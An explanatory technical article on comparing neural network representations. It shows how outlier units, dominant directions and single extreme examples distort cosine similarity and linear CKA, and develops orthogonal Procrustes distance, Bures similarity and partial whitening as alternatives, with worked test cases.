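# Outlier-robust alternatives to CKA and cosine similarity for comparing neural representations

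## How outliers take over cosine similarity and CKA

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, the activations of the layer's units. Researchers often want to know how similar two layers' activations are, for example to see whether two networks trained from different random starting points end up alike, or whether one language model descends from another. A measure of representational similarity gives the answer as a single score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues more than thirty such measures. Much everyday work uses either cosine similarity, which compares two activation vectors, or centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two whole tables of activations.

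Cosine similarity and CKA are both normalised sums of products, so large values dominate small ones. A single unit with huge activations can push either score close to 1 for representations that otherwise have nothing in common. CKA can also fall close to 0 because of one extreme input, even if the representations match exactly on every other input.

### Representation matrices and invariances

Suppose a researcher runs $n$ inputs through a network and records a layer with $p$ units in a table with one row per input and one column per unit. Subtracting each column's mean centres the table and gives the representation matrix $X$. Another network or layer gives a matrix $Y$ for the same $n$ inputs, possibly with a different number of columns.

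Geometrically, $X$ is a cloud of $n$ points around the origin. The first principal direction is the one along which the cloud is widest, and each later one is the widest at right angles to all earlier ones. The singular value $\sigma_i$ measures the spread along the $i$-th direction, and its square is proportional to the variance there. The vector $u_i$ contains the positions of the $n$ examples along that direction, scaled to length 1. Two representations share a direction when they arrange the examples along it in the same way, even if different units carry the pattern.

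Two networks almost never produce identical activations, so a useful measure has to ignore some differences. A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying it to either representation leaves the score unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues arrange the common transformations in a hierarchy. The mildest is reordering the units, since their numbering is arbitrary. Rotations and reflections include reorderings and preserve every distance and angle between examples. Uniform rescaling multiplies all activations by one positive constant. Invertible linear maps form a much broader group. They can stretch one direction a thousandfold while squashing another, as long as no direction collapses to zero.

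A similarity measure should arguably ignore all invertible linear maps, because the next layer's weights could undo any of them without changing the network's output. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) gave two reasons against this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. First, they proved that a measure with this invariance gives the same score to every full-rank representation once a layer has at least as many units as there are examples, because a linear map can then turn any such representation into any other. Second, they pointed out that training depends on scale. Gradient descent learns first along the directions of largest variance, and networks trained from different starting points tend to develop similar large principal components. They therefore argued for invariance only to rotation and uniform rescaling.

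A measure's invariances determine how exposed it is to outliers. If a measure is invariant to every invertible linear map, rescaling a direction doesn't change the result, so large directions get no extra weight. Measures that are sensitive to scale, such as CKA, give the most weight to the directions with the largest scale, which may reflect a meaningful feature or one abnormal unit. CKA's designers partly intended this emphasis on large directions.

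### Cosine similarity

For two vectors $a$ and $b$ with $d$ coordinates each, cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d}a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Its numerator has one term per unit, so each unit's contribution is easy to see.

Suppose two vectors each have 768 coordinates, a common width for language models of the BERT generation. Both have the value 50 in one coordinate, and their other 767 coordinates are +1 or −1, chosen independently in each vector. The shared coordinate contributes 2,500 to the numerator of the cosine, while the other products mostly cancel, summing to 0 give or take 28. Each squared length is 2,500 + 767 = 3,267, so the cosine is about 2,500/3,267 ≈ 0.77, although the vectors agree by more than chance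 in just one coordinate. Without that coordinate, the cosine would be 0, give or take 0.04. With a shared value of 100, it would be about 0.93. As the common coordinate grows, the two vectors converge in direction, according to a lemma in *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025).

A value of 50 is plausible. In the final layer of the language model XLNet, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured one unit with a mean activation of 180, while the other units averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. They found that one to five such units often dominate cosine similarity in the transformers they tested. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that similar units strongly inflate cosine similarity in Gemma-3 4B and 12B.

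Timkey and van Schijndel also distinguish units with a large mean from units with a large variance. If a unit sits at 50 for every input, it lifts all cosines towards 1, but differences between pairs still come from the other units, and subtracting the mean removes the problem. If the unit instead swings between −50 and 50 across inputs, its mean is already zero and centring does nothing. In the example above, pairs of inputs would score 0.77 when the unit has the same sign for both and −0.77 when the signs differ, so one unit would determine almost all the variation in the score.

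### Linear CKA

Cosine similarity needs matching coordinates, and two separately trained networks have none. Kornblith and colleagues got round this by comparing relations between examples instead. The matrix $XX^{\mathsf T}$ has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, and its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product between examples $i$ and $j$. The matrix $YY^{\mathsf T}$ does the same for the other network and has the same size, however many units that network has. Linear CKA is the cosine between these two matrices, each written out as one long vector:

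$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\mathsf T},\,YY^{\mathsf T}\rangle}{\lVert XX^{\mathsf T}\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^{\mathsf T}\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is by design invariant to rotation and uniform rescaling.

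Rewriting the formula in principal directions makes its weighting visible. Let $\sigma_i$ and $u_i$ belong to $X$, and let $\tau_j$ and $v_j$ be the corresponding quantities for $Y$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\sigma_i^2\,\tau_j^2\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\tau_j^4}}.$$

The term $\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2$ is 1 for a shared direction and 0 for unrelated ones. A shared direction with the same singular value $\sigma$ on both sides gets weight $\sigma^4$, the square of its variance. So if one shared direction has ten times the singular value of another, it has a hundred times the variance and gets ten thousand times the weight. CKA is also a cosine, but outliers dominate it even more than they dominate ordinary cosine similarity.

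*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the effect by starting with random noise and adjusting it step by step to raise its CKA with a reference dataset that had two principal components. The adjusted data captured the stronger component first, and the weaker one only when the score was already high.

A feature's scale can also change without the network gaining any information. If a network stores one feature in a hundred identical units instead of one, the variance along that feature grows a hundredfold and its influence on CKA grows accordingly. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists duplication and unequal feature scaling among the factors that change raw linear CKA, and constructs pairs of networks that compute the same function but whose score tends to zero.

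### Three things called outliers

The literature uses "outlier" for at least three things, and they call for different remedies.

An outlier unit is a column of the representation matrix whose activations have far larger magnitude or variance than those in the other columns. Some authors call it a rogue dimension.

A dominant direction is any direction in activation space that accounts for a large share of the variance. It may align with a single unit or combine hundreds of units, none of which looks unusual alone.

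An outlier example is one input (a row, not a column) whose activation vector lies far from all the others. In language models each row is often a single token, so the outlier may be one token in a particular position.

Rotation shows why it matters whether an outlier is a unit or a direction. Suppose a layer has 101 units, and its activation matrix has one singular value of 10 and 100 singular values of 1. A suitable rotation spreads the large direction evenly across the units, so that they all have the same variance and none stands out as an outlier. CKA is unchanged because it is invariant to rotation. A common precaution is to drop the highest-variance units before computing CKA, and *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) drops the top five in its experiments. This helps if the excess variance is concentrated in those units, but hardly helps if it is spread across many. Deleting extreme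 examples doesn't remove a unit that swings widely on every input.

Outlier examples, outlier units and dominant directions often occur together. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that in every transformer examined so far, a few coordinates reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical activation, concentrated at a single token position. That position is an outlier example, its large coordinates are outlier units, and together they can produce a dominant direction. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging activations over all tokens gave cosines of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs, because one early token dominated the average. The remedy was to leave out a token position rather than a unit.

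Some models concentrate their variance much more than others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with such spikes, one or two principal directions account for 50 to 90% of the variance at the affected depths. Llama-3-8B peaks at 30 to 40 and belongs to a group of models whose variance is spread over hundreds of directions. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured variance by unit rather than by direction and found milder concentration. The largest unit held about 9% of the variance on average (1 to 17% across models), and the top five together held about 19%.

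### Three test cases

Three small constructed cases isolate these effects. Each has an exact answer under linear CKA, and each is easy to rerun with another measure.

| Case | What the two representations share | What differs | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-unit case | One outlier unit with singular value 10 | 100 unrelated directions of singular value 1 on each side | 0.990 |
| Moved-example case | 9,999 of 10,000 examples | One example, moved without limit in one representation | about 0.0005 |
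| Noise case | 10 directions with singular value 10 | 990 unrelated directions of singular value 0.1 on each side | 0.999999 |

In the shared-unit case, the shared unit adds $10^2\times10^2=10{,}000$ to the numerator, and the unrelated directions add nothing. Each factor of the denominator is $\sqrt{10{,}000+100}$, because each of the hundred unrelated directions contributes $1^4=1$, so CKA is 10,000/10,100 = 0.990. The shared unit has variance 100, and the hundred other directions together also have variance 100. Half of the variance in each representation is therefore unrelated to the other representation, but it lowers CKA by only about 0.01.

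A unit with half the variance is extreme compared with the 9% average in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, but the effect also occurs at 9%. If two representations share a unit with 9% of the variance, and the remaining 91% is spread evenly over 1,000 unrelated directions, CKA is still 0.91. With 100 unrelated directions, it is 0.49. Spreading the remaining variance over more directions increases the outlier's influence because CKA squares the variances, which shrinks small ones relative to large ones. Real variance is not spread evenly, so these figures give only a rough idea of the effect's size.

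The same arithmetic applies to the noise case. The ten shared directions contribute 100,000 to the numerator, while the 990 weak directions add only 0.099 to the sum in each denominator factor, so CKA is within about a millionth of 1. This high score looks right if the weak directions, which hold just 1% of the variance, really are noise. If they carried something the network uses, the same score would hide a real difference. A measure that gives weak directions more weight will therefore detect the disagreement in the shared-unit case, but it risks reporting an unimportant disagreement in the noise case.

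CKA is robust to noise only when the noise is weak. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives an upper bound on CKA when one of two otherwise identical representations also contains strong irrelevant noise. If the signal spans $k$ directions over $P$ examples, the bound is on the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, which is close to 0 when $P$ is much larger than $k$.

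The numbers above are for unrelated representations with exactly zero overlap, which never happens in finite samples. With few examples and many units, even random directions overlap by chance, and CKA sums these overlaps. For two independent matrices of Gaussian noise with $d$ units and $n$ examples, the standard estimate is near $d/(d+n)$, or about 0.91 for 1,000 units and 100 examples. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found this inflation in model fingerprinting, where investigators use a high CKA as evidence that one language model derives from another. A debiased estimator largely removed it. This sampling error is separate from any outlier and would appear even if all singular values were equal.

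### What one moved example does

The value for the moved-example case comes from a theorem by Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They start with a centred representation $X$ and make a copy. In the copy they leave a subset $S$ of the examples where it is and push all the others a distance $c$ in some fixed direction. As $c$ grows without limit, the linear CKA between original and copy tends to

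$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\cdot\;\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)}.$$

In the first factor, $\rho$ is the share of examples in $S$. The factor equals 1 when $S$ is half the data and shrinks towards 0 as $S$ gets smaller.

The next factor compares the squared length of the mean of $S$ with the average squared length of all examples. It measures how far the subset's centre was from the overall centre in the original. If the two groups had the same centre there, this factor and the limit are both 0, because the original has no gap that matches the large one in the copy.

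The last factor contains the participation ratio, $\mathrm{PR}=(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions. It estimates how many directions a representation effectively uses. The ratio is 25 when the variance is split equally among 25 directions, and near 1 when a single direction has almost all of it.

The limit does not depend on the direction of the push. Centring makes pushing one example equivalent to pushing all the others the opposite way, so the theorem also covers a lone outlier, with $S$ containing just that example. For 10,000 examples, $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is 1/9,999. The middle factor is 1 if the moved example started at an average distance from the centre, and the last factor is 5 if the participation ratio is 25. The product is about 0.0005, even though the two representations agree perfectly on the other 9,999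 examples.

Moving one example very far makes its diagonal entry in $YY^{\mathsf T}$ so large that all the other entries become negligible. CKA is then approximately the same diagonal entry of $XX^{\mathsf T}$ divided by the Frobenius norm of $XX^{\mathsf T}$. In units of the average squared length, the entry is 1 and the norm is $10{,}000/\sqrt{25}=2{,}000$, so the ratio is 1/2,000.

The example has to move a long way to lower CKA much, though. Suppose it moves in a direction along which the other examples do not vary. With the same numbers, a move of ten times the typical distance from the centre leaves CKA at 0.999. A move of about 45 times the typical distance lowers it to 0.71, and one of about 140 times lowers it to 0.1. Davari and colleagues moved single points among a small image classifier's activations for 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs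 in ten classes). CKA fell, but they describe the distance it took as relatively high.

A group of examples doesn't have to move as far as a single example to lower CKA. By the same algebra, 100 of the 10,000 examples moving together bring CKA down to 0.71 at about 4.5 times the typical distance, assuming they had no common direction before. The effect is even stronger when half the data moves. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring unit cubes in 1,000 dimensions and slid one cube away from the other. CKA quickly dropped below 0.2, even though the points within each cube kept the same arrangement. The theorem gives a limit of about 0.11 for this case.

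### Block structure

Groups of extreme examples also arise naturally. Researchers often plot the CKA between every pair of layers in a network as a heatmap. In very wide or deep networks, these heatmaps show large bright squares, where many consecutive layers are nearly identical by CKA. This pattern is called the block structure, and it can be read as a sign that those layers do almost nothing. Two networks with the same architecture and training data can each have a block, yet the layers in one network's block can look quite different from those in the other's.

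Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced both facts to a small group of inputs. They studied ResNets, a family of image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of medical tissue scans. Inside a block, the first principal direction holds most of the variance. Most test images had projections near zero on that direction, but some had projections orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images looked alike within a network. They had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in an identical network trained from a different random start. A solid blue image produced even larger activations in the first network, but a solid white image did not.

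As the first principal direction's share of the variance approaches 1 in both representations, CKA reduces to $\langle u_1,v_1\rangle^2$, the squared cosine between the two first directions, and the other directions stop affecting the score. This inflates CKA between layers in the same block, whose first directions agree because they have the same dominant images. It also depresses CKA between networks trained from different initializations, because their dominant images differ.

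To test this, Nguyen and colleagues removed the dominant images from the evaluation data and recomputed CKA. Removing the top 10% eliminated the block of high similarity in all three training runs of the 164-layer ResNet they examined, and in one run removing the top 1% was enough. Three runs of one architecture is a small sample, and 10% of the data is more than a few outliers. But the networks had not changed, so the block cannot be evidence that their layers treat ordinary images identically.

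Nguyen and colleagues do not consider the blocks a pure artefact. Background colour is a real regularity in the dataset, and these networks respond to it strongly. When the researchers trained networks on images with randomly altered colours, which makes background colour a less reliable signal, the block structure weakened.

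## Orthogonal Procrustes distance

Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one representation's points to bring them as close as possible to the other's, then measures the remaining difference. CKA instead compares relations between examples. Both ignore rotations, but Procrustes distance weights a shared direction by its variance rather than by the square of its variance, as CKA does. This makes it much less sensitive to an outlier unit, but an outlier example can still badly distort the score.

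### Finding the best rotation

Suppose $X$ and $Y$ have the same number of columns. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix $Q$ that minimises $\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F$, where $Q$ can be any rotation or reflection, meaning any square matrix with $Q^{\mathsf T}Q=I$. Reflections have to be allowed because swapping two units is a reflection. Squaring the gap and multiplying out gives

$$\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^{\mathsf T}Y^{\mathsf T}X).$$

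The first two terms don't depend on $Q$ because rotation preserves lengths, so the best $Q$ is the one that maximizes the trace.

The orthogonal matrix $Q$ that maximizes $\operatorname{tr}(Q^{\mathsf T}Y^{\mathsf T}X)$ comes from the singular value decomposition $Y^{\mathsf T}X=ASB^{\mathsf T}$, where $A$ and $B$ are orthogonal and $S$ is diagonal with non-negative entries $s_k$. The trace then equals $\sum_k s_k z_{kk}$, where $z_{kk}$ are the diagonal entries of the orthogonal matrix $B^{\mathsf T}Q^{\mathsf T}A$. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is at most $\sum_k s_k$, and $Q=AB^{\mathsf T}$ reaches that maximum. Schönemann (1966) published this solution for use in psychometrics in *A generalized solution of the orthogonal procrustes problem*. Unlike Green's earlier solution, it also works for matrices with less than full column rank, which matters for layers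 with redundant units.

The sum of a matrix's singular values is its nuclear norm, written $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$. The Procrustes distance is therefore

$$d(X,Y)=\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_*}.$$

Dividing the best overlap by the sizes of the two matrices gives the Procrustes similarity, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{Proc}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F}.$$

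The angular version is $\theta=\arccos\mathrm{Proc}(X,Y)$, an angle between 0° and 90°. If both matrices have Frobenius norm 1, the squared distance is $2-2\,\mathrm{Proc}$.

Papers use similar names for different measures in this family, so the numbers are easy to confuse. A Procrustes similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° and a distance of 1 at unit norm. Cloos and colleagues rescale the angle to a score between 0 and 1, so the same pair scores 0.33. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) uses the squared distance at unit norm, which ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2.

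### Why the triangle inequality matters

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams et al., 2021) aims to analyse thousands of networks together with standard tools such as clustering and nearest-neighbour search. Many of these tools assume a true metric, which is a distance that is symmetric, is zero only for equivalent representations, and obeys the triangle inequality. The triangle inequality guarantees that two networks close to a third are also fairly close to each other. Without it, a cluster can contain pairs that are far apart.

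Subtracting a similarity from 1 gives a dissimilarity that can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose three layers have one unit each, and their activations over the examples form vectors in one plane at 0°, 30° and 60°. Neighbouring layers have similarity cos 30° = 0.866, so their dissimilarity is 0.134. The outer two have similarity 0.5, so their dissimilarity is 0.5, which is more than 0.134 + 0.134. The angles between the vectors do satisfy the inequality, as does the unsquared Procrustes distance. The squared Procrustes distance doesn't, because at unit norm it equals 2(1 − similarity).

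Such violations also occur in real data. Williams and colleagues applied the subtracted version to recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain and found that 17 of the 1,128 pairs of regions broke the inequality with at least one third region. For the first layer of a large collection of image classifiers, 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs broke it. Hierarchical clustering of the brain regions gave somewhat different trees for the two versions, with a similarity of about 85%. Taking the arccosine instead of subtracting prevents the violations and requires no extra computation.

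The proof relies on the alignment being a rotation. Let $Q_1$ be the best rotation of $Y$ onto $X$, and $Q_2$ the best rotation of $Z$ onto $Y$. Then $ZQ_2Q_1$ is one possible alignment of $Z$ with $X$, so

$$d(X,Z)\le\lVert X-ZQ_2Q_1\rVert_F\le\lVert X-YQ_1\rVert_F+\lVert YQ_1-ZQ_2Q_1\rVert_F.$$

The last term equals $\lVert Y-ZQ_2\rVert_F=d(Y,Z)$, because applying $Q_1$ to both matrices doesn't change the distance between them. The argument would fail for an alignment that stretched some directions, because that would change the distance. Williams and colleagues prove the result for any group of distance-preserving linear maps and call the resulting distances generalized shape metrics. For example, restricting the group to reorderings of the units gives a stricter metric that matches units one to one. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) extends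 the approach to networks whose responses to the same input vary.

### How much each direction counts

The difference from CKA is clearest when two representations share all their directions, so that $u_i=v_i$ for every $i$, and differ only in how much spread they have along each one. The singular values of $Y^{\mathsf T}X$ are then the products $\sigma_i\tau_i$, and the two scores become

$$\mathrm{Proc}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i\tau_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_i\tau_i^2}},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2\tau_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}\sqrt{\sum_i\tau_i^4}}.$$

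Procrustes similarity is the cosine between the two lists of singular values, while CKA is the cosine between the lists of their squares. A shared direction with ten times the singular value of another therefore gets 100 times the other's weight in Procrustes similarity and 10,000 times in CKA.

Cloos and colleagues derived the same contrast for a direction that stops matching. They took a dataset, replaced its activity along one principal direction with random noise of equal variance, and compared the result with the original. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along direction $i$ and $k$ the replaced direction. With many examples, the noise has almost no overlap with the other directions, and the scores are approximately

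$$\mathrm{Proc}\approx1-\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}\approx1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Procrustes similarity thus falls by exactly the direction's share of the variance. Suppose one direction holds 50% of the variance and five others hold 10% each. Scrambling one of the weaker directions lowers Procrustes similarity to 0.90 and CKA to 0.97. Scrambling the strongest lowers Procrustes similarity to 0.50 and CKA to 0.17. Relative to share of variance, CKA understates changes in weak directions and overstates changes in strong ones. The formulas closely matched the scores Cloos and colleagues computed on five sets of recordings from monkeys.

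The angular score is much more sensitive to small losses than Procrustes similarity, because the arccosine is very steep near 1. Losing a direction with 1% of the variance lowers Procrustes similarity from 1 to 0.99, but lowers the angular score from 1 to 0.91.

Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from a layer of a language model, starting with the weakest. They had to delete 97% of the components before CKA showed a larger change than a new random seed causes. For Procrustes distance, they had to delete about 85%.

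### The three test cases

| Case | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | Angle | Distance at unit norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-unit case | 0.990 | 0.500 | 60° | 1.00 |
| Moved-example case | about 0.0005 | about 0.01 | 89.4° | 1.41 |
| Noise case | 0.999999 | 0.990 | 8° | 0.14 |

In the shared-unit case, the outlier unit contributes 10 × 10 = 100 to the nuclear norm, and the unrelated directions contribute nothing. Each representation has a total variance of 100 + 100 = 200, so the similarity is 100/200 = 0.5, which is the share of the variance the two representations have in common.

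In the noise case, the shared directions hold 1,000 of the total variance of 1,009.9, so the Procrustes similarity is 0.990. The 990 mismatched weak directions lower it by only about 0.01 because they hold only 1% of the variance. The same difference looks larger when expressed as an angle of 8°, so weak noise is likely to be visible in the angular version.

These values again leave out chance overlap between unrelated directions. Procrustes uses the rotation that best aligns the two representations, so chance matches raise its score. With 10,000 examples, this raises the shared-unit score from 0.50 to about 0.54, while CKA hardly changes. For two independent matrices of Gaussian noise with $d$ units and many more examples $n$, Procrustes similarity is about $0.85\sqrt{d/n}$. With 100 units and 10,000 examples, that is 0.085, against about 0.01 for CKA. Researchers should therefore compare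 a low Procrustes similarity with the score for shuffled examples before interpreting it as partial agreement.

The method fails in the moved-example case. As one example moves away, it accounts for nearly all of $\lVert Y\rVert_F$, so scaling to unit norm shrinks the other 9,999 examples towards the origin. The best rotation can then only line up the moved example with its original. The similarity tends to the length of that example's vector in $X$ divided by $\lVert X\rVert_F$, up to a negligible correction. For an example at a typical distance from the centre, this ratio is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples. Leaving out the scaling doesn't help, because the raw distance then grows without limit.

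Procrustes similarity falls more slowly than CKA as one example moves away from the others. Suppose again that the example moves in a direction along which the others don't vary, and that the variance of $X$ is spread equally over 25 directions.

| Move, in multiples of the typical distance from the centre | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| 45 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
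| 140 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

Procrustes similarity falls to 0.71 only when a single example is moved about 100 times the typical distance, at which point that example holds half the variance in $Y$. It falls to 0.1 at about 1,070 times the typical distance. Procrustes similarity is therefore somewhat protected against a moderately extreme example, but little protected against the massive activations of language models.

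### Bures similarity and the link to CKA

Because it aligns units, Procrustes similarity appears to belong to a different family from CKA. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, showed that it belongs to both. Let $K_X=XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $K_Y=YY^{\mathsf T}$ be the matrices CKA uses. The normalised Bures similarity, which other researchers had proposed independently, is

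$$\mathrm{NBS}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}\big[(K_X^{1/2}K_YK_X^{1/2})^{1/2}\big]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}K_X\;\mathrm{tr}K_Y}}.$$

In quantum information theory, the numerator is called the fidelity, a measure of how hard two quantum states are to tell apart. The matrix $K_X^{1/2}K_YK_X^{1/2}$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $(Y^{\mathsf T}X)^{\mathsf T}(Y^{\mathsf T}X)$, and their square roots are the singular values of $Y^{\mathsf T}X$. The numerator is the sum of these singular values, $\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_*$, so the normalised Bures similarity equals the Procrustes similarity. CKA and Procrustes similarity both start from $K_X$ and $K_Y$ but compare them using different geometries.

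The two scores constrain each other only loosely. If $r_X$ and $r_Y$ are the ranks of the two matrices, Harvey and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{r_Xr_Y}}\le\mathrm{Proc}^2\le\min(r_X,r_Y)\,\mathrm{CKA}.$$

In the shared-unit case both ranks are 101, so a CKA of 0.990 is compatible with any Procrustes similarity from about 0.10 to 1. They report that the two scores can differ by a factor of two or three and advise against treating them as interchangeable.

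Procrustes similarity is much more closely related to CKA computed on the square roots of the two matrices, $K_X^{1/2}$ and $K_Y^{1/2}$. This version of CKA never exceeds Procrustes similarity, and equals it when the two representations share their principal directions. Taking the square root turns variances back into singular values, which undoes the squaring that makes CKA so sensitive to high-variance directions.

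A later paper looks at the difference in terms of what a linear readout can extract. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, fit a linear decoder to each representation for the same random target, with a penalty on large weights, and measure how far apart the two decoded signals are on average. For the penalty that corresponds to linear CKA, the average squared difference is $\lVert K_X-K_Y\rVert_F^2$. With both matrices scaled to trace 1, so that both representations have unit norm, they prove

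$$\frac{d^4}{R}\;\le\;\lVert K_X-K_Y\rVert_F^2\;\le\;\frac{4d^2-d^4}{R},$$

where $d$ is the Procrustes distance and $R$ is the participation ratio of $K_X-K_Y$, which counts roughly how many directions the difference occupies. A small Procrustes distance forces the decoded signals to be close. Close signals force a small Procrustes distance only when the difference occupies few directions.

Procrustes distance can be large even when the decoded signals are similar. In the shared-unit case, the difference is spread over 200 directions, so $R=200$. The Procrustes distance is 1, but the average squared difference between the decoded signals is only 0.005, compared with an average squared length of 0.25 for each signal. Reading the hundred weak directions takes large weights, which the penalty discourages, so both decoders rely almost entirely on the shared outlier unit. A decoder free to use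 large weights could also read the weak directions, and Procrustes distance includes their mismatch.

This asymmetry agrees with what Cloos and colleagues found on one dataset, where a high angular Procrustes score implied a high CKA but not the reverse. It doesn't always hold for the scores, because the bound concerns $\lVert K_X-K_Y\rVert_F$, and CKA also divides by the Frobenius norms of the two matrices, which are small when the variance is spread over many directions. With the moved example at 45 times the typical distance, the Procrustes similarity is 0.91 but CKA is only 0.71.

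### Practical choices

Two layers often have different widths. Adding columns of zeros to the narrower matrix places its points in the larger space without moving them relative to one another. Harvey and colleagues point out that the nuclear-norm formula gives the same answer without padding, and that the triangle inequality still holds. Reducing both representations to the same number of principal components also works, but it discards the lowest-variance directions and so can change the score.

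Whether to scale representations to unit norm depends on whether a difference in overall scale should count. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) notes that the raw Procrustes distance is sensitive to overall scale, while the angular version isn't. If $Y=2X$, the raw distance is $\lVert X\rVert_F$ and the angle is zero. Overall scale is usually arbitrary across networks with different architectures, so unit norm makes sense there. The raw distance may suit a study of one network during training, where growth in the activations could be of interest.

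Computing the orthogonal Procrustes distance takes a moderate amount of computation. Forming $Y^{\mathsf T}X$ for $n$ examples and $p$ units takes on the order of $np^2$ operations, and its singular value decomposition adds about $p^3$. With 10,000 examples and 768 units, the decomposition is the smaller part.

Convolutional layers in image networks are harder to compare because they produce a grid of activations for every channel. Flattening the grid, so that each combination of position and channel is a separate unit, turns a 32 × 32 grid with 128 channels into 131,072 columns and makes the $p^3$ term prohibitive. Williams and colleagues instead treat each grid position as a separate example and rotate only the 128 channels. This takes less computation and keeps track of where in the image an activation occurs, which the flattened version ignores. It also needed fewer images in their tests,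 where the flattened distance was still rising at 10,000 images while the channel-only distance settled sooner.

### When one direction still dominates

A single direction can still account for most of the Procrustes similarity score. In the shared-unit case, the entire score of 0.5 comes from one unit. If two models shared a direction with 90% of the variance, about the most extreme concentration in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, they would score at least 0.9 regardless of the rest of their activations.

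Procrustes distance reduces the influence of an outlier direction by giving it a weight equal to its share of the variance. For the unit with 9% of the variance in the previous section, CKA was 0.91 or 0.49, depending on how widely the remaining variance was spread. Procrustes similarity is 0.09 in both cases, apart from chance overlap. This mostly removes the outlier problem at 9%, but if the direction holds 90% of the variance, a researcher would still have to remove it or use a measure that depends less on variance.

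Procrustes similarity weights features by variance, so a feature with 1% of the variance counts for 1% even if the network relies on it heavily. Williams and colleagues adjust this weighting with partial whitening, which replaces each singular value $\sigma$ with $\alpha\sigma+(1-\alpha)$ before the alignment. At $\alpha=1$ the singular values are unchanged. Lower values of $\alpha$ bring them closer together, and at $\alpha=0$ they are all equal, which leads to canonical correlation analysis. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) treats $\alpha$ as one of the two settings of a shape metric, along with the number of dimensions.

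At $\alpha=0.5$, the shared-unit case falls from 0.50 to 0.23, which is a clear improvement if the outlier unit is meaningless. But the noise case falls from 0.99 to 0.50, because the 990 weak directions now account for about half the variance. The effect of a given $\alpha$ also depends on the overall scale of the activations, so the two representations need a common scale before whitening.

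## Canonical correlation, SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) weights every direction in a representation equally, regardless of its variance. An outlier unit therefore counts no more than any other, but a direction that contains only noise counts as much as a meaningful one. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) reduce the weight of weak directions, which makes them less resistant to outliers than CCA. All three methods need many more examples than units.

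### Whitening and matching

Harold Hotelling introduced CCA in 1936 as a way to relate two sets of variables. Applied to neural networks, it finds a weighted sum of the units in $X$ and a weighted sum of the units in $Y$ whose activations correlate as strongly as possible across the examples:

$$\rho_1=\max_{w,z}\frac{\langle Xw,\,Yz\rangle}{\lVert Xw\rVert\,\lVert Yz\rVert}.$$

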